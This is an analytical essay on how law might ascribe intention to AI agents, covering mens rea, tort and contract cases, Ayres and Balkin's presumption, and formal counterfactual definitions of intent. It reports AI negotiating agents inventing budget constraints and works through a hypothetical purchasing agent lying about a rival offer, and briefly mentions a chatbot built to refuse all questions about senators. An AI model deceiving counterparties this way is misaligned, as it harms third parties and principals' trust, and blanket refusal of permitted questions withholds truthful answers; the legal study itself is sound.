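# Ascribing Intention to AI Agents by Objective Legal Tests, and Charging It to Developers and Deployers

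## What the law means by intention, and why AI agents strain it

In law, a person intends a result when they act to bring it about and, in some fields, when they act knowing it will follow. Many legal rules depend on intention. It separates murder from careless killing, which is a lesser crime or none. A dealer who knowingly lies about a car commits fraud, but an honest mistake usually isn't fraud. Courts worked these rules out for human beings and later extended them to companies, which have no minds of their own but have staff who know things and make plans.

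Legal rules about intention are hard to apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task through several steps and act on the world, for example by sending messages or making purchases. Philosophers dispute whether such a system can intend or know anything, but judges have to decide commercial claims before that dispute is settled. Some legal scholars therefore want courts to use ascribed intention, which is an intention the law treats an actor as having because of its conduct and circumstances, regardless of what, if anything, was in its mind. Parts of the law already judge people this way, but difficulties arise where the law depends on what a person actually thought.

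### The ladder of fault

An offence's mental element, or *mens rea*, is the state of mind it requires. The best-known American scheme for classifying mental elements is in the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and professors, published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. The scheme has four levels, and a builder who throws a plank off a roof and hits a passer-by could have acted at any of them.

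The builder acts purposely if hitting the passer-by was his "conscious object". He acts knowingly if he only wanted the plank off the roof but was aware that it was "practically certain" to hit somebody, say because a crowd stood underneath. He acts recklessly if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", for example by throwing the plank when he knows that people use the path. He acts negligently if he should have thought of passers-by but didn't. For recklessness and negligence, the lapse must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so ordinary clumsiness is not a crime. Strict liability requires none of these four mental states, so under it the builder is liable for the injury however careful he was. The Code mostly confines strict liability to minor violations and to offences in other statutes whose legislators plainly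 intended it.

Proof of a more culpable mental state satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so proof of purpose is always enough where an offence requires only recklessness. If a statute names no mental element, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it does not exist.

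Purpose, knowledge and recklessness, unlike negligence and strict liability, are defined in terms of consciousness or awareness. Read literally, then, the Code does not allow a finding of purpose, knowledge or recklessness for software that is aware of nothing, however cunning its behaviour looks.

### The boy and the lawn chair

In the Code, "intentionally" means "purposely". Tort law, which covers civil wrongs a victim can sue over, defines intention more broadly. Under section 8A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the field, an actor intends the consequences he desires and also those he believes are "substantially certain to result" from his act. This definition covers the builder who sees the crowd, even though he has no wish to harm anyone in it.

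The usual teaching example is the Supreme Court of Washington's *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955). Brian Dailey, aged five years and nine months, moved a lawn chair in Ruth Garratt's back yard. Garratt went to sit where it had been, fell, and broke her hip. Her sister testified that Brian had pulled the chair away on purpose. The trial judge instead accepted Brian's account that he had taken the chair to sit on it himself, then noticed Garratt about to sit down and tried too late to push it back under her. The judge found that Brian had not wanted to hurt her or play a prank, and dismissed the claim.

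The Supreme Court held that Brian would still have committed a battery, an intentional harmful contact, if he knew with substantial certainty when he moved the chair that Garratt would try to sit there. It sent the case back for a finding on what he knew. According to the torts casebook chapter *Intentional Harm*, the trial court then found that he had the necessary intent and awarded $11,000, which was upheld on appeal in 1956.

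This rule requires certainty. The court quoted a comment in the earlier Restatement that an actor who realises he is creating "a very grave risk" may be negligent or even reckless, but does not intend the harm. A bottler who knows that one bottle in 100,000 will explode is a harder case, as is a developer who expects a small share of an agent's messages to be lies. A finding of intention can cost a defendant a good deal of money. The victim's own carelessness is no defence to an intentional tort, punitive damages become possible, and a debt for "willful and malicious injury" survives bankruptcy.

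### What the actor thought, and what others would think

The test in *Garratt* is subjective because it depends on what the actor in fact intended, knew or was aware of. Brian's age mattered only because it affected what he could have understood, and the court did not ask what a sensible five-year-old would have realised. Under an objective standard, a court compares conduct with an external measure, whatever the actor thought. Negligence is objective because its measure is reasonable care. Recklessness combines both standards, since the actor must actually have noticed the risk, but the gravity of ignoring it depends on how a law-abiding person would have behaved.

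Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never simply described a person's mental state and is better understood as a tool for allocating responsibility. They note that juries infer intent from circumstantial evidence, and that courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge and convict corporations by imputing their employees' knowledge to them. The jury example gives their argument less support than it needs, because a jury that infers knowledge from conduct is still looking for knowledge, and a defendant who can show that he had none goes free. *Garratt* went back to the trial court because that court had made no clear finding about what a small boy knew. Corporate imputation is a better precedent, although even there the court starts from what human beings knew.

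Objective tests often refer to "the reasonable person", a phrase that covers two easily confused figures. The reasonable actor is an imagined person or system whose conduct sets the level of care the defendant must meet, as in the Code's definition of negligence. The reasonable observer, on whom contract law relies, is an imagined onlooker who decides what meaning others would take from the conduct. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case that Gervais and Nay discuss, a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and behaviour had reasonably led the buyer to believe he was serious.

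The Massachusetts model jury instructions on *Misrepresentation* (2021) use the reasonable person as both an observer and an actor. If a plaintiff says that the defendant's actions amounted to a false statement, the jury must decide whether a reasonable observer would understand them that way, and the plaintiff's own impression is not enough. If the plaintiff claims that the defendant spoke carelessly, the jury must decide whether he used the care of a reasonable actor in making the statement. The observer test changes little for an AI agent, because people can read an email from a machine as well as one from a clerk. The actor test is harder to apply, because somebody has to decide whether the standard should be that of a careful human, a careful company or a well-made piece of software.

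### A lie that nobody planned

Suppose a company wants to buy equipment that a seller has priced at $95,000. It deploys a purchasing agent, which runs on a model from another firm, and tells it only to get the lowest price. The agent writes to the seller that a competitor has offered the same equipment for $80,000. There is no such offer. The seller believes the message and cuts the price to $80,000. Nobody at the company or the firm that supplied the model suggested the lie, approved it or saw it before it went out.

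The buying company is the deployer, meaning whoever puts an agent to work for its own purposes or offers it to users. It is also the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The firm behind the model is the developer, meaning whoever trains or substantially modifies the model an agent runs on.

The story is plausible. Gervais and Nay had two AI agents negotiate a software licence, without a script, in a hundred simulated sessions. They told one to minimise cost, maximise flexibility and secure the source code, and the other to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Every session ended in agreement, but the agents made up budget ceilings and claimed cost constraints that appeared nowhere in their instructions. These falsehoods were useful to their side, and no one had asked for them. Bluffing about one's own budget is milder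 than inventing a competitor's bid, however, and both negotiators were software. Gervais and Nay also describe the tactic as consistent without giving a rate.

An invented offer can also be grounds for a deceit claim. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp* (1954), a tenant sued the new owners of his building for deceit over a false story about someone else's offer. Massachusetts courts had long dismissed such stories as sales talk, but in an earlier round of the same dispute, in 1952, the state's highest court held that this one, together with a threat of eviction, could support a claim.

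If a human purchasing clerk had sent the message, the seller would have a fairly ordinary fraud case. Under the Massachusetts instructions, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant made a false statement about something important to the decision, knew it was false or made it in reckless disregard of its falsity, and intended the plaintiff to rely on it. The plaintiff must also prove that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The seller can show the falsehood, its importance, the reliance and a loss of up to $15,000, but it is hard to say who could have had the required knowledge and intention. The company's managers did not know the message existed, and the developer's engineers had never heard of the seller. The agent wrote the sentence, but whether it knew anything is disputed, and the seller cannot sue it.

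Fraud is easier for the seller to prove under Massachusetts law than the word suggests. A speaker who could easily have checked the truth but didn't counts as reckless, even if he believed what he said. In some cases, mostly about property sales, courts there have also required no further proof of intent to deceive when a party stated a checkable falsehood as something it knew. A seller could try to use both rules against the company, but they apply only if the message was the company's own statement, and a manager who never saw it will say that it was not. The seller could also claim negligent misrepresentation, which requires only a lack of reasonable care. But the defendant must have supplied the statement to guide the plaintiff in business, and a bluff by the other side fits that description poorly.

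### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) named this kind of situation in *The responsibility gap*, long before agents like this one existed. He argues that it is just to hold people responsible only if they have control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual gives the operator control by listing what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for using it as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it behaves otherwise. This arrangement no longer works when a machine keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer could not predict what the lift would learn. Because the lift learns by trial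 and error, it has to make some mistakes, and no programmer could have removed them all beforehand. Matthias holds that a responsibility gap exists where nobody has enough control over a machine's action to assume responsibility for it.

The purchasing agent raises the same problem even if it learns nothing after its release, because an instruction to get the lowest price leaves the choice of means to the software. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives a copyright example. A user asks a system for a report on market trends, and it launches further agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. The user made a lawful, general request, did not know of any particular infringement and may have been unable to supervise the copying. The developer can reply that it sells a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses, and both defences get stronger as the software acts more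 independently.

The gap is easy to exaggerate as a claim about law in general. Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of his article, and he concedes in a note that the lift's maker might still be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) points out that people are also liable for harm they could not control under strict liability for animals and under product liability rules. But those rules mainly cover personal injury and property damage, and a seller who gave an undeserved discount has suffered neither. The gap is most serious where liability requires a mental element, as it does in fraud.

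Gervais and Nay think agency law already handles most of this, because a principal who delegates discretion bears the risk of how the agent uses it. That seems right for the terms of a contract, but vicarious liability for fraud requires that someone first commit the fraud. Vicarious liability is liability for another's wrong, without fault of one's own, because of one's relation to the wrongdoer. An employer is liable for a clerk's fraud because the clerk committed one. If nobody lied knowingly, the company is not vicariously liable for fraud unless a court is willing to treat the AI agent's message as a knowing lie.

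### Person, intention, payment

The seller's case raises three questions. Is the AI agent a legal person, able to hold rights, owe duties and appear as a defendant? Can a court treat its conduct as intentional? Who pays? Gervais and Nay assign these questions to separate layers, which they call status, attribution and governance.

Brian Dailey's case shows that the answers can differ widely for a single defendant. He was a legal person at five, and Garratt could sue him through a guardian. The trial court had to consider the case a second time to decide whether he had intended the contact. Collecting $11,000 from him was a separate problem, since parents are not generally liable for their children's torts and household insurance may exclude intentional injuries. A corporation, by contrast, is a legal person with money but no mind, and courts attribute its employees' intentions to it.

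Alexander and colleagues find that the law classes AI systems as objects everywhere their legal status has been decided, though they expect this to produce incoherent results for some future systems. The attribution of intention is much less settled. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, for instance, would have courts presume the intention, which doesn't require the agent to be a person.

Some critics suspect that ascribing intention to an AI agent implicitly grants it personhood, because a court that says the agent lied seems to be treating it as a person. Gervais and Nay answer that attribution holds for one legal purpose at a time, so conduct that counts as intentional in a tort claim need not count as a crime, and that the resulting liability falls on a human being or a company. This answer is persuasive for a claim like the seller's, which is about who bears a $15,000 loss. But punishment also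 expresses blame, and Gervais and Nay decline to ascribe a guilty mind to software for that purpose.

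## Ayres and Balkin's proposal: presumed intention and reasonable conduct

If a rule requires intention and a program has none, the people who use the program may escape liability. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin want courts to prevent this by applying objective standards, which already govern much human conduct. The essay is only eleven pages long and leaves much unsaid, but several later writers on AI agents disagree with it.

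Ayres and Balkin would place liability on people and companies, not on the program itself. They compare the program to an agent working for a principal and describe three ways liability could arise. A principal could be liable for what the program does on their behalf, as an employer is for an employee. People could be liable for carelessness in designing, training or supervising the program. A company that hosts a program for others to use could be liable for failing to make it reasonably safe. In general, they say, nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they use an AI agent instead of a human one.

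### Two strategies

One strategy is for courts to presume that AI programs "intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions". If a program sends a false invoice and the recipient foreseeably pays it, the court would treat the program as having intended the payment.

The other strategy would impose a duty of reasonableness on the people who design, maintain and implement an AI program. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human actor, they would have to behave reasonably instead. Where the rule for humans is already negligence or something stricter, it would stay the same. For example, a company that uses a program to do a fiduciary's work, which means putting the client's interests first, would owe its clients the same very high standard of care as a human fiduciary. Carelessness would therefore always be enough for liability when the harm comes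 through an AI program, even where a careless human would not be liable.

Ayres and Balkin call the two strategies mirror images because each uses an imagined state of mind and ignores the real one. Under the presumption, the court imagines that the defendant had a certain intention and applies the ordinary rule for people who have it. Under the duty of reasonableness, the court imagines a careful person and compares the defendant's conduct with that person's. The comparison between the strategies obscures the fact that the presumption concerns the program's conduct, while the duty concerns the conduct of the people behind the program. A company could therefore satisfy the duty and still lose under the presumption.

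Contract law is also a doubtful example of holding people to a standard of behaviour, which is how Ayres and Balkin classify it. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, where the seller of a farm said he had been joking, the court ascribed to him an intention to sell without asking whether he had behaved carefully. Contract law is therefore a precedent for ascribing intention, and a better one than the tort rule they rely on.

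### Holmes and the falling beam

Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later sat on the US Supreme Court, defended judging people by an external standard in *The Criminal Law*, the second lecture in his book *The Common Law* (1881). He argued that the chief purpose of punishment is to prevent harm, and that a law against murder achieves this if people do not kill, whatever they feel about it. On his view, legislators and judges can therefore require everyone to behave as well as an average prudent man, and people with less sense than average can be punished if they fall short.

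Holmes divided intent into two parts, foresight of a consequence and a wish for it. Murder does not require the wish. Someone who leaves a newborn baby naked outdoors to die commits murder even if he would be glad for a stranger to save it. Holmes then defined foresight by an external standard, "what a man of reasonable prudence would have foreseen" from the facts the defendant knew. His example is a workman on a roof who throws a heavy beam into the street of a large city at midday. Anyone of common understanding would realise that people are passing below, so if the beam kills someone, the workman is guilty of murder even if he never thought of them. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the same thoughtless workman would be negligent at most.

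This external standard had limits. The workman must actually know the circumstances that make his act dangerous. If he has good reason to think the space below is a closed yard used as a rubbish heap, the death is an accident. The danger must also be great. Holmes classed blowing up a barrel of gunpowder in a crowded street as murder, but killing someone there by careless riding as manslaughter in the ordinary case. A prudent man could foresee a death from either act, so the degree of danger separates the two crimes.

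Holmes thought some crimes still required a real intention, because the act alone did no harm. Lighting a match near a haystack is dangerous only if the person means to burn the haystack. Taking a horse is theft only if the taker means to keep it from its owner for good. Intention in these cases is evidence of what the person would have done next. Holmes's fourth lecture, *Fraud, Malice, and Intent*, argued that civil wrongs do not require actual wickedness either, even when they have names such as fraud.

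Ayres and Balkin do not cite Holmes, and their presumption is broader than his test. It applies to any foreseeable consequence, however small the danger, and they do not specify which facts the program must have had. In a summary of the essay for the Oxford law faculty's blog, they describe the existing legal presumption as applying to actors "given the state of their knowledge". That qualification comes close to Holmes's requirement that the workman know what lies below, but it does not appear in the essay.

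An external standard is in one respect easier to defend for software than for people. Holmes admitted that it falls hardest on people who err through ignorance or folly and may be morally blameless. This unfairness is not a concern for a program, although the standard can still be unfair to the company that pays.

### Can a developer be chilled?

Courts and legislatures sometimes require a subjective standard, and Ayres and Balkin think the best reason for doing so is to protect human liberty. Their main example is American defamation law. A public figure who sues over a false statement must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If an honest mistake were enough for liability, people would be afraid to criticise the powerful and would hold back true statements along with false ones. The Supreme Court gave the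 same kind of reason in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), on criminal threats. Because an AI program has no liberty to lose and cannot be frightened into silence, Ayres and Balkin conclude that this argument for a subjective standard does not apply to it.

But the defendant is the developer, not the program. A developer that may have to pay for careless falsehoods about a senator can protect itself by making its chatbot refuse all questions about senators' misconduct, and users then lose the true answers too. Ayres and Balkin insist that human beings are "always the real parties in interest", so by their own view they should have asked whether liability would chill those human beings.

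The First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. In a June 2024 draft, Ayres and Balkin cited Toni Massaro, Helen Norton and Margot Kaminski, who had predicted that constitutional defences of AI speech would rest on listeners' rights. Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' rights generally receive the same level of protection as speakers' rights. They point out that courts do not excuse a knowing libel of a public figure just because an audience might want to hear it.

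This reply does not help Ayres and Balkin much. The disputed cases are careless falsehoods, which the actual malice rule protects when a person says them about a public figure. If listeners' rights lead to the same standard as speakers' rights, the actual malice rule applies to chatbots too. Ayres and Balkin add that a subjective standard makes little sense for something with no subjective intentions, but a court could apply it to the developer's staff, who do have such intentions.

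The essay gives no evidence of how much useful speech a negligence rule would suppress. It should suppress less than strict liability would, since a developer that tests its model and filters its output sensibly would not have to pay for every error that gets through. The objection also matters less in commerce. A seller gains nothing from hearing about a competing bid that does not exist, so the liberty argument does not count against applying an objective test to the purchasing agent.

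### False accusations by chatbots

Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal to two problems. In the first, someone asks a large language model to list a certain person's crimes, and the model lists crimes that never happened, with dates. Mark Walters had already brought a similar complaint in 2023, when he sued OpenAI over a false summary of a lawsuit.

Ayres and Balkin do not use the presumption in this case, although it seems to fit, since a false list of crimes will foreseeably damage a reputation. They write that, because the model lacks intentions, it makes no sense to ask whether it acted with actual malice. They compare the model with a defectively designed product, which courts often judge by weighing the risks of the design against its usefulness. They do not want courts to compare it with a careless journalist, because a journalist is supposed to research a subject before publishing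 and a language model does not work that way.

The rest of the analysis covers what designers and users should do. Designers should choose training material carefully, build filters, test the system, update it as new problems appear, and warn users when the risk of defamation is high. A warning does not excuse a careless design. If one company trains the model, another adapts it and a third offers it to the public, each company's duty depends on its part. Users who publish a chatbot's accusation should first take reasonable steps to check it, at least until models become reliable enough to trust.

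Only one of their rules depends on a state of mind, that of the human user. If a user writes a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, Ayres and Balkin would treat that as actual malice. This applies the ordinary law to a person who really has a purpose. The other rules rely on the duty of reasonableness.

Even if they had used the presumption, it would not have established actual malice, which depends on what the speaker knew or suspected about the truth of the statement. A presumption about consequences can establish that the program meant to harm someone's reputation, but not that it knew the accusation was false.

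### Copyright and the safe harbour

Copyright is a stranger example, because an infringer is liable whether or not he meant to copy. Ayres and Balkin's draft quotes the 1983 ruling over George Harrison's song "My Sweet Lord", in which the court held that unconscious copying still infringes. Intention matters mainly to the remedy and to liability for other people's copying. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, and someone who deliberately encourages others to infringe can be liable when they do.

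Some copying by a language model is foreseeable, so a court that presumed the model intended it could find the copyright infringement wilful. Statutory damages for a thousand works could then reach $150 million. But Ayres and Balkin say that nobody can argue that a model wilfully infringed, because models lack intentions. They ask instead whether the people who designed and used the model acted reasonably.

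Ayres and Balkin propose a safe harbour, a rule that protects anyone who takes specified precautions. It would work through fair use, the American defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts normally assess fair use by comparing a particular new work with the original. Ayres and Balkin think this is impractical for a system that can recombine its training data into endless new works. A court would instead ask whether the AI company had done enough to reduce the risk of infringement, and if it had, its practices would be fair use.

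The precautions might include a filter that blocks output too similar to the training material. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, already lets users block suggestions that match public code, and YouTube compares uploaded videos with a database of protected works. Another filter could catch prompts that contain unlicensed works, since users can now paste in very long documents. Companies might also have to update their filters and remove material when copyright owners ask. Ayres and Balkin consider licensing as an alternative, perhaps through a collective body like those that license music for performance. They doubt it would be enough, because training data includes the work of so many small producers, and some authors are impossible to find.

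The safe harbour depends entirely on the duty of reasonableness, but it is in tension with what Ayres and Balkin say about that duty. They introduce it as a replacement for purpose, knowledge or recklessness, and they say that strict liability should stay strict for AI. Liability for copyright infringement is already strict. The safe harbour would give a careful AI company a defence that a person who copies unconsciously does not have, unless his use is fair under the ordinary test. It would therefore loosen liability, though that may be sensible given how many works are involved.

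A bill they cite as an analogy in a footnote fits the general scheme better, because it would have replaced a mental element with a test of reasonable conduct. Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced the bill, which concerned AI in finance, in December 2023. It would have removed the need to prove *scienter*, or guilty knowledge, for violations of securities law, and made a person liable unless he had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

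### Foreseeable is much less than certain

So neither application tests the presumption, and it has little authority behind it. Ayres and Balkin support it with one comment on section 8A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the substantial-certainty rule. That rule requires actual knowledge and near certainty, but the presumption requires neither.

Suppose that one in 200 of an agent's messages misstates a price. An error in the next message is foreseeable, but its probability is only 0.5 per cent. No one intends that error under section 8A, but the program does under the presumption.

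The strongest objection to the presumption is that it turns almost any accident that would support a negligence claim against a human into an intentional wrong when software causes it. Negligence is largely a failure to guard against harm that one ought to have foreseen, and a court applying the presumption would treat a program as intending every foreseeable consequence. A warehouse robot that clips a worker because of a badly placed sensor would therefore have committed a battery, with the heavier consequences of an intentional tort.

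Ayres and Balkin would presume intention only "where necessary", but this limit gives defendants little protection. The presumption is necessary whenever a rule requires intention, and a plaintiff's lawyer can choose to plead such a rule.

Everyday errors give equally odd results. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) mentions a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. It is foreseeable that shopping software will sometimes overpay, but it would be strange to conclude from that that the bot intended to waste its user's money.

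Gervais and Nay would be less troubled, because they think substantial certainty already "blurs the line between intent and risk creation". They have a point, since both tests depend on how predictable the harm was. But in *Garratt v. Dailey*, the lawn chair case, even a very grave risk would not have counted as intention, so substantial certainty requires much more than foreseeability.

Whether a harm was foreseeable also depends on how broadly it is described. The purchasing agent's lie was easy to foresee if it is described as a false statement by an agent under orders to save money, but perhaps nobody could have predicted that the agent would invent an $80,000 offer from a competitor. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence and personal injury, warns that developers will call a harm unforeseeable because the agent caused it in a novel or obscure way, and argues that courts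 should not accept this. A presumption of intention based on foreseeability would let developers use the same argument to dispute intention.

Ayres and Balkin also do not say how a defendant could defeat the presumption. If it is rebuttable, meaning that it binds the court only until the other side disproves it, the defendant could call an expert to testify that software has no intentions. Ayres and Balkin agree that it has none, so this defense would always succeed. The presumption can work only if defendants cannot rebut it by showing that the program lacks a mind. They would then have to contest whether the consequence was foreseeable, and the presumption would in effect be a rule that treats foreseeable harm as intended.

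### The purchasing agent under both strategies

The purchasing agent told a seller about an $80,000 offer that did not exist, and the seller cut its price by $15,000. Under the presumption, the agent intended the seller to believe the message and lower the price, because both were foreseeable. This establishes one of the two mental elements of fraud. The presumption does not establish the other, that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, because the falsity of a message is not a consequence of sending it.

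The seller therefore needs a separate rule about what an AI agent knows. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025), which argues that the law should sometimes require AI agents to be designed to obey it, suggests that an agent might count as knowing any information it received while running. The purchasing agent's files contained no offer for $80,000, so a court could fairly conclude that the agent made its claim without any basis, which is at least close to recklessness. If both elements were established, the buying company would be vicariously liable, as it would be for a clerk who lied.

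The duty of reasonableness raises different questions. Did the company tell the agent not to make claims about other bidders without a supporting document? Did anyone test it in mock negotiations, or check messages of this kind before they went out? Had the developer looked for a tendency to invent facts under pressure to save money? In this example, the company told the agent only to get the lowest price, so the seller has a good argument that the company acted unreasonably. Allowing the claim would still change the law, because the seller could recover for something like fraud by proving only carelessness.

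If the company and the developer had taken every reasonable precaution and the agent lied anyway, the seller would bear the $15,000 loss under the duty of reasonableness. The company would normally have to pay if a human clerk had told the same lie in the course of his job, however carefully it had trained and supervised him. The company therefore gains by replacing the clerk with software, which Ayres and Balkin say should not happen. They also say that principals should answer for what AI agents do on their behalf, but under the duty of reasonableness there is no fraud for the company to answer for. Some form of ascribed intention is needed here, and a case like this would have tested their presumption better than either of the examples they chose.

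O'Keefe et al. offer a way to judge the lie without calling it intentional. They discuss the minor crime of making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property, which normally requires knowledge or recklessness. An AI agent could be said to commit a version of this crime if it made the false statement when a reasonable person, with the same information and cognitive capabilities, would have expected the harm. They would call this "deceptive business practice*", with an asterisk to distinguish it from the human crime. A reasonable buyer with the purchasing agent's files would have expected the seller to lose money by believing the message, so the lie meets the test. The asterisk is useful because it stops a court from applying the penalties for deliberate wrongdoing to a harm that was merely foreseeable. But O'Keefe et al. present this as one of several possibilities, and their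 aim is to decide whether an agent has followed the law, not who should compensate the seller.

### Is the program really without intentions?

Critics have attacked the proposal from opposite sides. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, object that it makes software sound too human. They fear that describing programs as having intentions and duties will encourage legal personhood for software, and that companies will then use the software to avoid liability. They would rather control agents by technical means, such as limits on what other programs allow an agent to do. Their fear has some basis. Air Canada once argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, though the tribunal rejected the argument. But Desai and Riedl acknowledge that Ayres and Balkin end by asking which people should be responsible.

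Gervais and Nay criticize the essay as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that a program without a mind cannot have intentions, so responsibility must always trace back to a human being. The label is only partly right, because Ayres and Balkin deny that programs have intentions but would let courts ascribe intentions anyway. Gervais and Nay cite that idea with approval in a footnote.

It may be wrong to deny that AI agents have intentions. O'Keefe et al. note that an intention arguably consists, at least in large part, of a plan or disposition to do what furthers a goal and avoid what frustrates it. Software could have such a disposition without being conscious. They say that if an AI agent keeps trying to persuade a vulnerable person to send money to its principal, few people would deny that it intended, in some relevant sense, to get the money. In *Intentionality is a Design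 Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) go further and propose to score this kind of intention from behaviour, although they have not yet validated their test.

Ayres and Balkin allowed for this. Writing in 2024 about the programs of the day, they described a language model as something that generates text or images on request. That description fits a chatbot that answers one question better than an agent that bargains with a seller over many messages. If such an agent can have intentions in the functional sense, applying a blanket presumption means ignoring useful evidence of what it intended. The purchasing agent might have mistaken an old quotation for a current offer, or invented a competitor to bring the price down. The seller's loss is equally foreseeable in both cases, so the presumption treats them alike, although only the second looks like a lie.

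## Definitions of intention that can be tested on software

To distinguish a lie from a mistake, a court needs a definition of intention that lets it use evidence to decide whether the software had one. Philosophers and computer scientists have written several such definitions, none of which requires the software to be conscious. They give largely the same result for the purchasing agent's lie but different results for side effects.

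### Intention as a plan

Most work on intention in AI starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described an intention as a plan to which the agent has committed itself. Intending differs from wanting, since people want things they never try to get, and someone who hates exercise may still intend to go to the gym. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) uses the phrase "choice with commitment", which the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque coined in 1990, and lists what the commitment involves. The agent has to work out how to carry out the intention and keep track of whether its attempts are working, but it need not intend every side effect it expects. Its intentions must also be consistent with one another. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) gives the example of someone in London who intends to fly to Los Angeles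 tomorrow and so cannot also intend to fly to Shenzhen.

An observer can look for all of this in the purchasing agent. Suppose the seller asks which competitor offered the equipment for $80,000. An agent that intends the seller to believe the story now has to find an answer, and will probably make up a name. In later messages, it will avoid mentioning that nobody else stocks the equipment. The seller's salesperson also loses a commission because of the discount, but the agent's plan doesn't depend on that loss, so the agent would change nothing if it learned that the salesperson was on a fixed salary.

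Bratman's account describes what an intention does, but not what it is like to have one. In a 2019 essay on copyright, Mala Chatterjee and Jeanne Fromer similarly separate the functional properties of a mental state, such as how it directs behaviour, from its conscious properties. They argue that some legal rules may depend only on the functional ones. Their example is the "volitional" act that American courts require for direct copyright infringement, which judges have often assumed no machine could perform. This approach requires lawyers to examine each rule separately. The *Model Penal Code*'s phrase "conscious object" looks like a hard case, although "conscious" could just mean "deliberate" there. Gervais and Nay go further and read legal intent as functional in contract, tort, corporate and criminal law.

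The law may not require a plan for intention. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) relies on a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, under which a person intends a result if they want it, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A man who punches a stranger in sudden anger meets these conditions without planning anything. A program may also meet them if it has learned by trial and error which move leads to reward in each situation, even if it has no model of the world to predict what the move will do. According to the article, though, calling such a habit a belief may stretch the word too far.

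*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the lack of an agreed formal definition of intention as an open problem, and notes that a well-known textbook called the search for one "the road to hell". English judges have mostly declined to define it. In *R v Moloney* (1985), Lord Bridge told trial judges to avoid explaining intent and to leave it to "the jury's good sense".

### Would it have lied anyway?

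*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) bases its definition of intention on a counterfactual. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would have acted differently had the action not affected that outcome.

Suppose the purchasing agent expects a lie to lower the price to $80,000, but also expects the extra bargaining to delay delivery, which would cost its principal $5,000. Lying would then cost $85,000 in total, compared with $95,000 for honesty, so the agent lies. If it instead expected the price to stay at $95,000 whatever the seller believed, lying would cost $100,000 and the agent would be honest. The agent lies only because it expects the seller's belief to lower the price, so it intends the seller to hold that belief.

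By contrast, the agent foresees that the salesperson will lose the commission but does not intend it. If the salesperson were going to lose it whatever the agent wrote, lying would still cost $85,000 and honesty would still cost $95,000, so the agent would still lie.

The formal definition holds the outcome fixed at the value the lie produces, not at the value honesty would produce. It needs a causal model of the situation, the probabilities the agent assigns to different circumstances, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is from the agent's point of view. Let EU(a) be the expected utility of an action a, meaning its average utility weighted by probability. Let EU(a′ | S as under a) be the expected utility of an alternative a′ if the outcomes in a set S nevertheless took the values that a would have given them. An agent that does a intends to affect an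 outcome if that outcome belongs to some set S for which

EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′ | S as under a)

and no smaller part of S is enough to make the inequality true. The maximum is over a "reference set" of alternatives. In other words, if the agent could have those outcomes for free, it would have no reason left to prefer what it did.

The purchasing agent's utility is the negative of its cost, so lying scores −85,000. If the seller came to believe in the rival offer without any lie, honesty would cost only $80,000, because there would be no delay. Since −85,000 is less than −80,000, the inequality holds and the agent intends to affect the seller's belief. If the salesperson lost the commission without any lie, honesty would still score −95,000, so the inequality fails. A set containing both the belief and the commission would satisfy the inequality, but the belief alone is enough, so the commission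 is not part of what the agent intends to affect.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a step to identify which result the agent intends. The intended result must have the highest expected utility of those the agent thinks possible. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death. Likewise, the purchasing agent intends the seller to believe the message, even if the agent knows the seller may see through it.

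Like Ayres and Balkin's presumption, this calculation covers reliance but not knowledge that the statement was false. Ashton mentions a possible test for knowledge, from the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch, under which an AI system knows a fact if the fact is practically certain by the system's own estimate. Under this test, if the purchasing agent estimated the chance of a rival offer at close to zero, it knew that there was none and intentionally deceived the seller.

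### Cases that break the simple test

The informal version of the test fails when an agent has two sufficient reasons. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, imagines a plane owner who bombs his own plane to collect on two insurance policies, either of which would be enough to motivate the crime. If either payout were guaranteed, he would still plant the bomb for the other, so under the informal test he intends neither. The formal definition avoids this result by letting S contain both payouts.

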